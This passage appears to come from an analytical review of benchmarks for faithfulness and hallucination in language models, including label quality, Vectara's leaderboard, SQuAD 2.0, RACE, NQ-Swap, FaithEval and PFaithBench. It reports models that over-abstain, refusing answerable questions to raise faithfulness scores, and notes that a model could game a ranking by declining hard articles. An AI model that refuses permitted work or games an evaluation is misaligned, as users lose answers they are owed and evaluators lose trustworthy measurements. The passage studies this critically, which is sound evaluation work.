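All of these scores treat the human labels as correct, and the quality of such labels is often impossible to check. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024, about half of them on summarisation. Only 22 described any steps to ensure quality, such as a pilot study or annotator training. Only six included examples in their guidelines, and 27 gave no figure for how well the annotators agreed.

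Under the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. But most datasets have only one human label per summary, and Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that annotators often label a summary faithful when most of it is right.

In their example, the first two sentences of a three-sentence summary are faithful and the third is not. With 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful, the labels are 1, 1 and 0. The strict rule takes the minimum, 0, so the summary fails. The mean is 2/3, and an annotator who goes by overall impression may well round this up and pass the summary.

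Zhang, Feng and Zhou had five openly available language models judge every sentence in four datasets to see which rule human labels follow. For each summary, they calculated the minimum and mean of the sentence judgements and measured how strongly each correlated with the human label. The table gives the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five judges. Its last two columns come from a follow-up audit of summaries labelled faithful in the datasets.

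| Dataset | Sentences per summary | Correlation of human label with minimum | Correlation of human label with mean | Judges for which the mean fits better | "Faithful" summaries in which all five judges flagged a sentence | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
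| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Mistakes by the judges could also produce the same pattern. A single false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but barely changes the mean. If a judge wrongly flags one faithful sentence in ten, and its mistakes are independent, a faithful summary of eight sentences has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of getting a minimum of 0. The minimum would then correlate poorly with the human labels even if the annotators had applied the strict rule perfectly.

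Zhang, Feng and Zhou calculated how often a judge could be wrong before the comparison stopped being valid. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On the other two datasets, the comparison holds for any error rate below 50%. An annotator then labelled 492 sentences without seeing the judges' verdicts, and all five judges had error rates below the limits. The highest error rate was 28.6%, for Llama 3.1 8B on AggreFact-Other. The check covered only 25 summaries per dataset, but it makes judge error an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

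The evidence is uneven. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the differences between the two correlations are mostly small compared with their margins of error, and for some judges they are reversed. Zhang, Feng and Zhou showed by simulation that a small difference does not rule out bias. On AggreFact-CNN, the difference would be only 0.03 even if annotators had averaged on 60% of the summaries. The test therefore provides little evidence for or against bias on those two datasets.

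HaluEval has the clearest statistical result because it contains 20,000 summaries, but it is weaker evidence about human annotators than its size suggests. ChatGPT generated its hallucinated summaries, and its faithful ones appear to be CNN/DailyMail references, so many of the labels probably reflect how the dataset was built rather than a person's reading of the summary. AggreFact-Other is therefore the best evidence that people average.

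The audit was a more direct check. It covered summaries that the datasets label faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of these per dataset and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as unfaithful. Some contained invented details or attached a statement to the wrong person. Others, especially in HaluEval, contained website text such as navigation links that had ended up in the CNN/DailyMail references. In AggreFact-Other, all five judges had flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, and the audit suggests that about three in ten of all those labelled faithful contain an unsupported sentence. The sample was small, but it left out errors that at least one judge had missed.

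Such labels can distort the grading of detectors. A detector that can pass a summary with an occasional false sentence, as SummaC's averaging allows, may match human labels more often than one that applies the definition strictly. Collecting labels for each sentence and then applying the strict rule may not fully solve the problem. On two datasets with human labels for sentences, Zhang, Feng and Zhou found that annotators also sometimes passed a sentence that contained an unsupported claim.

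In QAGS-C, a set of 235 summaries from the QAGS project, three annotators judged each sentence and the majority decided. A summary failed if any of its sentences failed. The standardised form of SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries, uses a stricter rule and counts a summary as faithful only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* that many labels in both datasets are open to challenge.

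GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each summary, gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported phrase. Where the two models and the dataset's label did not all agree, two people reviewed the summary, covering all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. When both models differed from the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval.

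The adjudicators' decisions depended heavily on whether the models had flagged or passed a summary. Across the two datasets, they agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases where both models flagged a summary labelled faithful, but in only 27 of 40 where both passed a summary labelled unfaithful. This fits the idea that annotators often overlook errors that a reader can usually confirm once someone points them out.

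The design also favoured the models. The adjudicators were two of the researchers, neither of whom had experience with hallucination research. Before deciding, they saw the models' reasons and quotations but no arguments for the original annotators' labels. A fairer test would have hidden the source of each label and supplied arguments for both. The study also kept the original label wherever both models agreed with it, so errors that the annotators and both models had missed stayed in the data. The audit by Zhang, Feng and Zhou is somewhat better evidence of mistaken labels, although it too examined only sentences that models had flagged.

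With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 88% to 96% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86% to 90%. GPT-5 Mini seems to have missed errors that the others caught. It rated 19 summaries as faithful that were unfaithful according to both Gemini and the dataset's labels, and the adjudicators agreed with GPT-5 Mini on only one of them.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard, the best-known ranking of models by faithfulness in summaries, relies on one of these detectors, HHEM. It launched in 2023 with about 1,000 mostly short texts from sources including the BBC, CNN and the Daily Mail. Each model summarised the texts, and HHEM estimated the share of summaries that contained a hallucination. By 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 models, and the top models had similar scores.

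In late 2025, Vectara replaced the dataset with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are difficult, such as an extract from a technical manual on how a chip starts up. The articles are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Under the new prompt, the model must use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary to at most 20% of the passage's length. These instructions are much closer to the strict definition of faithfulness than the XSum prompt on the Hallucinations Leaderboard.

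HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate excludes articles that the model declined to summarise. Vectara therefore also reports an answer rate, since a model could otherwise improve its ranking by refusing difficult articles.

At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and far more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were also above 10%. Rates were higher for long and difficult articles. These figures are for models from late 2025 and do not apply to their successors.

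These results do not show that stronger models are less faithful in general, because longer summaries have more chances to fail. A summary counts as hallucinated if any part of it lowers HHEM's score enough. If each claim had a 1% chance of being unsupported, about 5% of summaries with five claims would contain an error, compared with about 14% of those with fifteen. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, which are worth checking before comparing two models. A model can also do well by copying sentences from the article, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge. The length limit restricts this but does not prevent it.

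The rates also depend on how often HHEM is wrong, and Vectara's announcement gives no accuracy figure for it on the new articles. False alarms can't be common for every model, since they make up at most 3.3% of the verdicts on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Missed errors are a bigger concern. The commercial version of HHEM that Bao and colleagues tested scored 55% on FaithBench, where every detector's most common mistake was to miss an unwanted error. The true rates may therefore be higher than the published ones.

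Studies of the older leaderboard disagree about how well it ranked models. Bao and colleagues considered its ranking close to that of the human annotators. In their results for all types of hallucination, five of the 45 pairs among the ten models are in the opposite order. In a similar comparison, Tamber and colleagues counted 16 reversed pairs for the leaderboard and six for FaithJudge. The two studies combined the annotators' labels differently, and the leaderboard may have changed between them.

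Vectara has a commercial interest in these results. It sells HHEM, the tool that scores the leaderboard, and high hallucination rates help sell such a product. The announcement of the redesign ends by inviting readers to contact the company about buying HHEM. However, Vectara's researchers also led FaithBench, in which their own detector performed little better than chance on difficult cases, and they released the FaithBench annotations for others to check. Outsiders cannot check the new leaderboard this way because the articles and the full details of the detector are private.

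## What do RACE and SQuAD 2.0 show about staying within a passage?

Every question in RACE and SQuAD 2.0 comes with a correct answer, so a simple program can do the marking. This avoids the need for a hallucination detector and the difficulty of judging free text. But the program checks only the answer, so a correct mark doesn't show that the model took the answer from the passage.

### RACE

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions from English exams that teachers wrote to test comprehension in Chinese students aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options, one of them correct, and the score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly.

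One passage is set in an English village at a time when the receiver of a letter paid the postage. A girl called Alice hands a letter back to the mailman and says she can't afford it. A gentleman pays for her, and she then explains that her fiancé had put signs on the envelope, so she already had his news. One question asks why she handed the letter back. The option "she had no money to pay the postage" repeats Alice's excuse, but the correct answer is that she already knew what the letter said. A model that only matches words will probably get this wrong.

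Crowdworkers labelled 500 RACE questions for Lai and colleagues. About 59% required reasoning within or across sentences, and 16% needed only word matching.

This makes RACE a demanding reading test, but it also makes faithfulness harder to measure. Another question asks how many hours a day a park is open, given opening hours of 8 am to 5 pm. A model that answers "eight" contradicts the passage, but the likely cause is bad arithmetic rather than a failure to stick to the text.

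The multiple-choice format also rules out some kinds of unfaithful output. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng et al., 2025) describes two standard ways to get an answer from a language model. One calculates how likely the model is to produce the full text of each option and picks the most likely. The other lists the options in the prompt and compares only the likelihoods of the letters A, B, C and D. In both cases the model writes no text of its own, so it can't add an unsupported detail or abstain.

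### Answering RACE questions without the passage

Readers can answer some RACE questions from general knowledge. Two of the five questions about Alice's letter ask where the first postage stamp was made and who thought of using stamps. Many people could answer "in England" and "Sir Rowland Hill" without reading the story.

Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, measured how well a model could answer reading comprehension questions without the passage. They first trained ELECTRA-large, a language model older than today's chat assistants, on RACE++, an enlarged version of RACE. Given the passage, the question and the options, it answered 85.0% of the test questions correctly. They then trained and tested the same design without the passages, and it still scored 57.3%.

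Some of that 57.3% comes from lucky guesses. Suppose the model could answer a share k of the questions without the passage and guessed at random among the four options on the rest. Then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.573, so k is about 0.43.

The model could often rule out some of the options without being sure of the answer. For example, one question asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. A reader can rule out David without seeing the passage. Liusie and colleagues measure this with an effective number of options, N = 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p and p is the probability the model gives to each option. If all four options are equally likely, H is 2 and N is 4. If the model excludes David and splits its probability equally among the others, N is 3. If it is certain of one answer, N is 1.

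People can use the same shortcuts. Three graduate students answered questions without seeing the passages. They got 92% right on the 100 questions where the model that saw no passages was most confident, and 32% on the 100 where it was least confident.

Some of the effect may still be specific to the dataset, because the model was trained on RACE++ questions and could have picked up habits of the people who write such exams. When Liusie and colleagues trained it without passages on COSMOSQA, a dataset of commonsense reading questions, it scored 38.7% on RACE++. That is well above chance, so quirks of RACE++ can't explain the whole effect, but well below the 57.3% it scored after training on RACE++. COSMOSQA is about a quarter of the size of RACE++, which may account for part of the drop.

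Later work found similar results. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) reports 86.8% accuracy on RACE++ with the passage and 59.4% without it. On Cambridge English exams, accuracy without the passage was between 49% and 51% at all four levels of difficulty. With the passage, accuracy was 90% at the easiest level but only 57% at the second hardest, where the passage added less than six percentage points. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, also found above-chance accuracy without the passage on tests that use transcribed conversations and recordings.

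These experiments used models trained specifically for such questions. Current general-purpose models have far more parametric knowledge, so they can probably also answer many RACE questions without the passage, though they may have learned less about the habits of exam writers.

None of this shows that models ignore the passage when they have it. A model may read the story about Alice, find that Rowland Hill proposed the stamp, and give the answer it would have recalled anyway. But accuracy is the same whether the model used the passage or its memory, so a correct answer to such a question is little evidence of faithfulness.

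To find questions that depend heavily on the passage, Liusie and colleagues subtracted the model's uncertainty with the passage from its uncertainty without it. On the 50 questions with the largest difference, the passage raised the graduate students' accuracy by about 70 points, compared with about 25 points on the 50 with the smallest. A version of RACE limited to questions with a large difference would better test whether a model uses the text.

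For a few questions, seeing the passage made the model less certain, and the model without the passage did badly. Liusie and colleagues attribute this to passages that disagree with general knowledge. These are the questions that distinguish a faithful model from one that relies on memory, but RACE has few of them. Other tests, such as NQ-Swap, create such conflicts on purpose.

Low scores on RACE are also hard to interpret. GPT-Neo 2.7B, one of the models on the Hallucinations Leaderboard, scored 35% with the passage in the same test program, according to EleutherAI's *tuning on eval harness*. This is far below ELECTRA's score without the passage. GPT-Neo had no special training on RACE, and brief training on many of the program's tasks raised its score by only one point. It may not have used the passages, but it may equally have failed to understand them or the test format.

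### Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0

In SQuAD 1.1, the first version of the dataset, every question had an answer in the passage, so a model could do well by choosing the phrase that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the passage supported it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) addressed this by adding 53,775 questions that their passages do not answer.

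Crowdworkers wrote these questions after seeing a whole Wikipedia article, with up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph alone could not answer. Each question had to mention things in the paragraph, since a model could otherwise spot unanswerable questions by their lack of shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type, so a question asking for a company needed a paragraph that named one. Workers saw the paragraph's existing SQuAD questions, which encouraged them to write in a similar style.

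One paragraph in SQuAD 2.0 mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and an unnamed 1937 treaty against hunting right whales and gray whales. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" is therefore unanswerable, and the plausible wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act". When models or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible answer the crowdworker had chosen.

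Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of the unanswerable questions by hand:

| How the question differs from the passage | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Asks about something the passage does not imply, in other ways than those below | 24 |
| Swaps a name, number or date | 21 |
| Uses an antonym | 20 |
| Uses a phrase that is incompatible with the one in the passage | 15 |
| Adds or removes a negation | 9 |
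| Adds a condition that nothing in the passage meets | 4 |
| Does not differ: the passage answers the question after all | 7 |

In SQuAD 2.0, "unanswerable" means only that the passage lacks the answer. For example, one passage reports a 2011 finding that a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered *Y. pestis*. A model that replies "Alexandre Yersin" is correct but gets no marks. In this respect, SQuAD 2.0 fits the strict definition of faithfulness better than RACE, which gives credit for a correct answer from any source.

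### Exact match and F1

The official scoring script, which Hugging Face distributes, first puts the model's answer and the accepted answers in lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if the model's answer is then identical to an accepted answer and 0 if it is not.

F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Its formula is the same as ROUGE-L's, 2L/(m + n), except that L is the number of words the two answers share in any order. If a question has several accepted answers, the script uses the one that gives the highest score.

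If the accepted answer is "Beyoncé and Bruno Mars", the answer "Bruno Mars" gets 0 for exact match and 0.67 for F1 (2 × 2/(2 + 4)). In an example from Hugging Face's *Metric Card for SQuAD v2*, the answer "Beyonce" gets 0 on both scores, because without the accent it counts as a different word.

Wordy answers also lose marks. If the accepted answer is "Bruno Mars", the reply "The answer is Bruno Mars" is faithful but fails exact match, the score the leaderboard uses. İrsoy and colleagues note that instruction tuning tends to make responses longer and more conversational, which causes trouble on tasks that require a short extract.

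For an unanswerable question, exact match and F1 are both 1 if the model returns an empty answer and 0 if it returns anything else, including "The passage does not say."

### A model that always abstains

The SQuAD 2.0 development set, which researchers use to compare models before the final test, has 11,873 questions, of which 5,928 can be answered from their passages and 5,945 cannot. If A is a model's exact-match score on the answerable questions and U is its score on the unanswerable ones, its overall score is (5,928A + 5,945U)/11,873, which is almost the plain average of the two.

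A model that always returns an empty answer therefore scores about 50 without reading anything. The table compares it with three other hypothetical models.

| Model's behaviour | Answerable | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0 | 100 | 50.1 |
| Finds every answer and never abstains | 100 | 0 | 49.9 |
| Finds 80% of the answers and abstains on 20% of the unanswerable questions | 80 | 20 | 50.0 |
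| Judges every question correctly, but writes "unanswerable" instead of leaving the answer empty | 100 | 0 | 49.9 |

The model that always abstains never makes an unsupported claim, but it is useless because it declines to answer even when the passage is sufficient, which is called over-abstention. The model that never abstains over-answers, meaning it gives an answer even when the passage doesn't support one. The model in the last row has neither fault but loses half its marks because of a formatting rule. All four models would look the same on a leaderboard that showed only the overall score.

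Real systems in 2018 did not score far above this level. On the test set, the best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried had an exact match score of 63.4, compared with 48.9 for always abstaining.

The scoring script can also produce a "best" score if it has the model's estimated probability that each question is unanswerable. It tries different cut-offs, replaces answers with abstentions where the probability is above the cut-off, and keeps the cut-off that scores highest against the correct answers. Abstaining on every question is one of the options, so the "best" score cannot fall below about 50 on the development set.

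### The results for mGPT and Starling-LM

In their blog post, Hong and colleagues gave separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions. At the time, mGPT, a multilingual model introduced in *mGPT* (2022), did best on the unanswerable questions, and Starling-LM 7B alpha, which is based on Mistral 7B, did best on the answerable ones.

The blog post gives no scores for these results and does not explain why mGPT did so well. Neither model is among the 20 in the later paper.

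The scoring rules may explain mGPT's result, though this is inferred from the code, not from mGPT's answers. According to Hugging Face's *Hallucinations Leaderboard*, the test used four worked examples and the standard SQuAD 2.0 scoring. The leaderboard's list of custom tasks on Hugging Face does not include SQuAD 2.0, so it presumably used the version in EleutherAI's test program. In that version, the worked examples answer "unanswerable" when the passage lacks the answer, but the scoring script accepts only an empty answer. A model that correctly followed the examples would therefore score 0 on every unanswerable question.

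The program also cuts off each answer at the first line break, so a model that begins with a line break returns an empty answer and gets full marks for abstaining. The program records how likely the model was to write "unanswerable", but this doesn't affect the ordinary scores because the code in Hugging Face's *SQuAD v2* turns an answer into an abstention only if that probability exceeds a threshold. The default threshold is 1.0, which no probability can exceed.

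If the leaderboard ran this code unchanged, mGPT probably came first because it often wrote nothing, not because it was good at recognising missing information. Hong and colleagues saw a similar result on SelfCheckGPT, which tests whether a model's repeated answers agree with one another. Mistral 7B OpenOrca scored best, partly because its answers were always empty and therefore identical.

Starling-LM's result is better evidence of skill, because a model can't match thousands of accepted answers by accident. But it doesn't show whether the model over-answers, since a model that never abstains loses no marks on answerable questions. To judge either model's faithfulness, a reader would need its scores on both the answerable and the unanswerable questions, and some of its answers.

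Other versions of the test avoid the formatting problem. UK Government BEIS's *SQuAD* describes one where the prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to reply "unanswerable" if the answer is missing, and the program counts that reply as correct. The same model could score very differently on the two versions, so SQuAD 2.0 results from different programs can be compared only after checking how each program treats abstention.

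### Surface cues in the questions

A model may abstain on the right questions without having checked the passage. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reports that 85% of SQuAD 2.0 questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable. Crowdworkers seem to have used negation as an easy way to make a question unanswerable.

Models can learn this habit. The same study added negations to questions that models had answered correctly, for example turning "Who invented the telescope?" into a question about who didn't invent it. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 repeated its original answer less than 3% of the time, compared with 48% to 94% for models trained on other datasets. The study attributes this difference to the pattern in the training data rather than to a better grasp of negation.

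Negation accounted for only 9 of the 100 unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues examined, so this cue can't explain most correct abstentions.

The crowdworkers tried to make the unanswerable questions look answerable, which probably removed some simpler cues. In 2018, the best system had an F1 of 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. Its F1 was 83.0 when the unanswerable questions were instead real questions paired with the wrong paragraph, and 89.6 when a program had made them by swapping words.

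However, the questions in SQuAD 2.0 are somewhat artificial. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018) found that SQuAD 2.0 had the most varied unanswerable questions of the three datasets, but that people would be unlikely to ask some of them without already knowing the passage. Many resemble the questions of a confused reader. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) classifies 800 unanswerable questions from two datasets in which people asked questions because they wanted the answers. One category is factual questions whose answers are on the web but not in the supplied article. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant about a company report is more likely to want something the report leaves out than to ask a confused question, so good results on SQuAD 2.0 may not carry over to that case.

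### How much room the tests leave

On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, people scored 86.9 on exact match and 89.5 on F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 answers per question from crowdworkers and scored the most common one. The workers knew that every paragraph would have both answerable and unanswerable questions, but the leaderboard's prompt does not include this information.

Models passed this level years ago. The highest exact match at the end of 2022 was 90.9, according to the Metaculus forecasting question *What will the highest Exact Match rate of the best-performing model* (2020). Even a version of DeBERTa-v3-large, a fairly small open model, reached 88.1 after training on the dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Add evaluation results on the squad_v2 config of squad_v2*.

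Mislabelled questions limit how much scores can still improve. If 7% of the "unanswerable" questions do have answers, as in the sample of 100, a perfect reader would lose about 3.5 points overall. The highest meaningful score would then be around 96, only five or six points above the best model of 2022, or slightly lower if the answerable questions also contain errors.

General-purpose models given only a few worked examples may still differ by much more than this. But those differences partly reflect wordiness, the handling of empty answers and how readily each model abstains, so a wide spread of scores does not mean the test separates faithful models from unfaithful ones.

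The human score of about 95% often quoted for RACE is the share of sampled questions that Lai and colleagues judged valid, meaning unambiguous and with a correct answer. They took this share, 94.5%, as the ceiling for human performance. The crowdworkers who actually took the test scored 73.3%, though some may not have read carefully. The best model in 2017 scored 44%, and by 2023 the figure for RACE++ was 86.8%, about eight points below the ceiling.

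Small differences within that range may be due to chance. EleutherAI gives a standard error of 1.5 points for GPT-Neo's score of 35%, which implies that its program uses only about 1,000 questions, compared with 4,934 in the full RACE test set. With 1,000 questions, two models that score around 90% would have to differ by about 2.6 points to make chance an unlikely explanation, assuming their errors are independent.

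The best of these scores are at least three years old, and models have improved greatly since. The strongest models now probably score close to the ceiling on both tests when the answer format causes no problems. The Hallucinations Leaderboard can't be used to confirm this, because its entry on Hugging Face's *hallucinations-leaderboard* page is dated June 12, 2024 and shows a runtime error.

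## What do models do when the passage contradicts their memory or lacks the answer?

A model can answer a question on a test like RACE correctly by using the passage or by recalling the answer from its parametric knowledge. Researchers can distinguish the two by altering the passage. If they replace the answer with a different one, a model that relies on the passage should give the new answer rather than the one it memorised. If they delete the answer, that model should abstain, while one that relies on memory can still answer.

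### NQ-Swap

NQ-Swap comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). It is based on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia. A program picked out the questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number. It then replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with a random answer of the same type from the dataset. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917, so the correct answer becomes "Taiwan". NQ-Swap has about 4,000 items, according to *AdaCAD* (2024), which uses it to test a method of generating text.

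Some of the substitutions in NQ-Swap are flawed, so even a careful reader would lose marks on it. When people marked the answer in a sample of the altered passages, they chose the substituted name 82% of the time, compared with 91% agreement on the original passages.

Longpre and colleagues looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. The memorisation ratio is p₀/(p₀ + p₁), where p₀ is the share of altered passages for which the model still gives the original answer and p₁ is the share for which it gives the substitute. A model that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30% has a ratio of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

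Versions of T5, a Google language model, rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time after being trained on Natural Questions. One version had a memorisation ratio of 27% on new questions whose answers had appeared in its training data, but only 1.5% on those whose answers had not. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from below 15% for the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion.

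Models also relied more on memory when fewer of their training passages contained the answer. This makes sense, since a model gains little during training from using passages that usually lack the answer.

In a sample of 40 "something else" answers, nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. One altered passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" (it means "the crazy chicken"), and the model answered "the oiled bird". The conflict apparently led it to give neither the passage's answer nor the right one. Another fifth were versions of the original or substituted answer that failed exact match, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam".

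T5 is now a very old model, so these figures are dated, but researchers still use the dataset. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), a study of how to steer models between memory and the passage, presents each NQ-Swap question without a passage, with the original passage, with the altered one, and with an unrelated one. The unrelated passage helps separate the effect of a contradiction from the effect of adding any text.

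### FaithEval

A program that swaps names can leave an odd passage behind. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, instead had a language model write the altered passages, and then checked them with a second model, human annotators or a search for the words of the new answer. The test has three parts:

- Unanswerable (2,400 items): the passage no longer contains the answer. One gives figures for Dallas commuters in 2015, but the question asks about 2009. The correct reply is "unknown".
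- Inconsistent (1,500 items): two documents support different answers, such as two names for the tiger in *Life of Pi*. The correct reply is "conflict".
- Counterfactual (1,000 items): the passage supports a false answer to a school science question, for example that wood is magnetic. The correct reply is the false answer.

The first two parts draw on ten older datasets, including RACE and the first version of SQuAD. Every prompt tells the model to use only the information in the passage. Prompts in the first two parts also tell the model when to reply "unknown" or "conflict".

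Ming and colleagues tested 18 models available by September 2024. All of them scored lower on the unanswerable passages than on the originals, by 14 to 68 percentage points. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, answered 75.8% of questions correctly with the original passages but abstained on only 7.4% of the unanswerable ones. On the inconsistent passages, the Phi-3 models averaged about 6% and the GPT-4 models about 89%.

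GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage. When given the counterfactual passages, it chose the answer they supported only 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a sample of the questions. The model often seems to have answered from memory instead of the passage, despite the instruction.

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists the counterfactual scores from FaithEval and notes that stronger models often did worse. Llama 3.1 scored 68.5% with 8 billion parameters but 55.2% with 70 billion, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 57.1% but the newer GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.2%. This fits the T5 results, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models tested, scored 73.9%, so a model that knows more doesn't necessarily ignore the passage.

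Phi-3-mini had the highest counterfactual score, 75.7%. Since the Phi-3 models rarely detected disagreements between two documents, this score may reflect a tendency to repeat whatever answer the passage offers, which the counterfactual part alone can't distinguish from faithfulness.

Instructions that help on one kind of passage can lower accuracy on another. When Ming and colleagues added the "conflict" instruction to ordinary passages with no conflict, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

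FaithEval is also still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on a model intended partly for legal work, uses the benchmark's unanswerable and inconsistent parts because lawyers often deal with incomplete or contradictory documents. It leaves out the counterfactual part.

### Perfect scores for refusing to answer

A model that always abstains gets about half marks on SQuAD 2.0 but would get full marks on a test with only unanswerable questions. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) reports a similar case in practice.

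The researchers inserted invented facts about the characters into text from Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, so that models could not know the answers from training. Each quiz had 30 questions. Some asked for a fact stated in the text, some required an inference, and some asked about things the text did not mention. The faithfulness score was the percentage of questions in the last group for which the model did not make something up. The researchers ran each quiz with a standard prompt and with a stricter one that told the model to reply "not mentioned" where appropriate and not to make anything up.

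When the text was as long as ChatGPT-5-mini accepts, the stricter prompt raised the model's faithfulness score from 73% to 90% but lowered its accuracy from 89% to 72% on stated facts and from 88% to 68% on inferences. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss of accuracy a "safety tax".

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili then scattered the facts through the text in different patterns. When most of the facts were near the middle, the stricter prompt lowered ChatGPT-5-mini's scores on both stated facts and inferences from 60% to 0%, while its faithfulness score rose from 80% to 100%. They conclude that the model was refusing to answer, so the faithfulness score is misleading on its own.

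These extreme results are less reliable than the averages, because each comes from a single quiz with about ten questions of each kind. The stricter prompt also doesn't explain all of them, since the model scored 0%, 0% and 100% under both prompts when the facts were packed even more tightly around the middle. Not every model became much less accurate under the stricter prompt. Averaged over all text lengths, DeepSeek-V3.2's faithfulness score rose from 86.7% to 91.2%, while its accuracy on stated facts fell by less than one point.

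### PFaithBench

In SQuAD 2.0, the wording of a question can reveal that it is unanswerable. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, remove this clue with PFaithBench (Pairwise Faithfulness Benchmark), which uses each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a slightly altered version that does not.

One question is when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The sufficient passage mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient passage is the same except that it omits "in Massachusetts in 1852". A faithful model should answer "1852" when given the first passage and "I don't know" when given the second, as the prompt instructs.

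The 3,344 pairs are divided into four subsets. In the first, which has 1,000 pairs, the answer depends on combining several passages, and the researchers replaced one of these with an irrelevant passage. Another 762 pairs come from the first version of SQuAD. The last two subsets have 791 pairs each and use the same questions, but the passages are factual in one and counterfactual in the other. For the last three subsets, a language model removed the key information from the passages or made it vague, and two postgraduate students discarded the rewrites that still supported an answer.

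An LLM judge labels each response as correct (C), wrong (W) or an abstention (IDK). If y⁺ is the response to the sufficient passage and y⁻ the response to the insufficient one, the main measures are:

- over-answering = P(y⁻ is C or W)
- over-abstention = P(y⁺ is IDK)
- leakage = P(y⁻ is C), the share of insufficient passages for which the model still gives the original answer
- decision accuracy = P(y⁺ is C or W, and y⁻ is IDK)
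- strict accuracy = P(y⁺ is C, and y⁻ is IDK)

Decision accuracy measures how often a model correctly chooses whether to answer or abstain, even if its answer is wrong. Strict accuracy also requires any answer the model gives to be correct.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 pairs and never abstains. It answers 95 questions correctly with the sufficient passages, so it would score 95% on a test that used only those passages. But it also answers all 100 questions with the insufficient passages, so its over-answering rate is 100%. Its decision accuracy and strict accuracy are both zero because it fails every pair. If 40 of the 100 unsupported answers match the originals, leakage is 40%.

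Zhang, Peng and colleagues report 39 sets of results for openly available models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, the newest from April 2026. They count these as 39 models, but 12 Qwen models appear twice, with and without a reasoning mode that works through a problem before answering. The table shows some of these results, as percentages averaged over the four subsets.

| Model | Correct with sufficient passage | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Decision accuracy | Strict accuracy |
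|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.5 | 23.0 | 7.5 | 69.9 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.8 | 32.6 | 7.7 | 60.7 | 49.5 |
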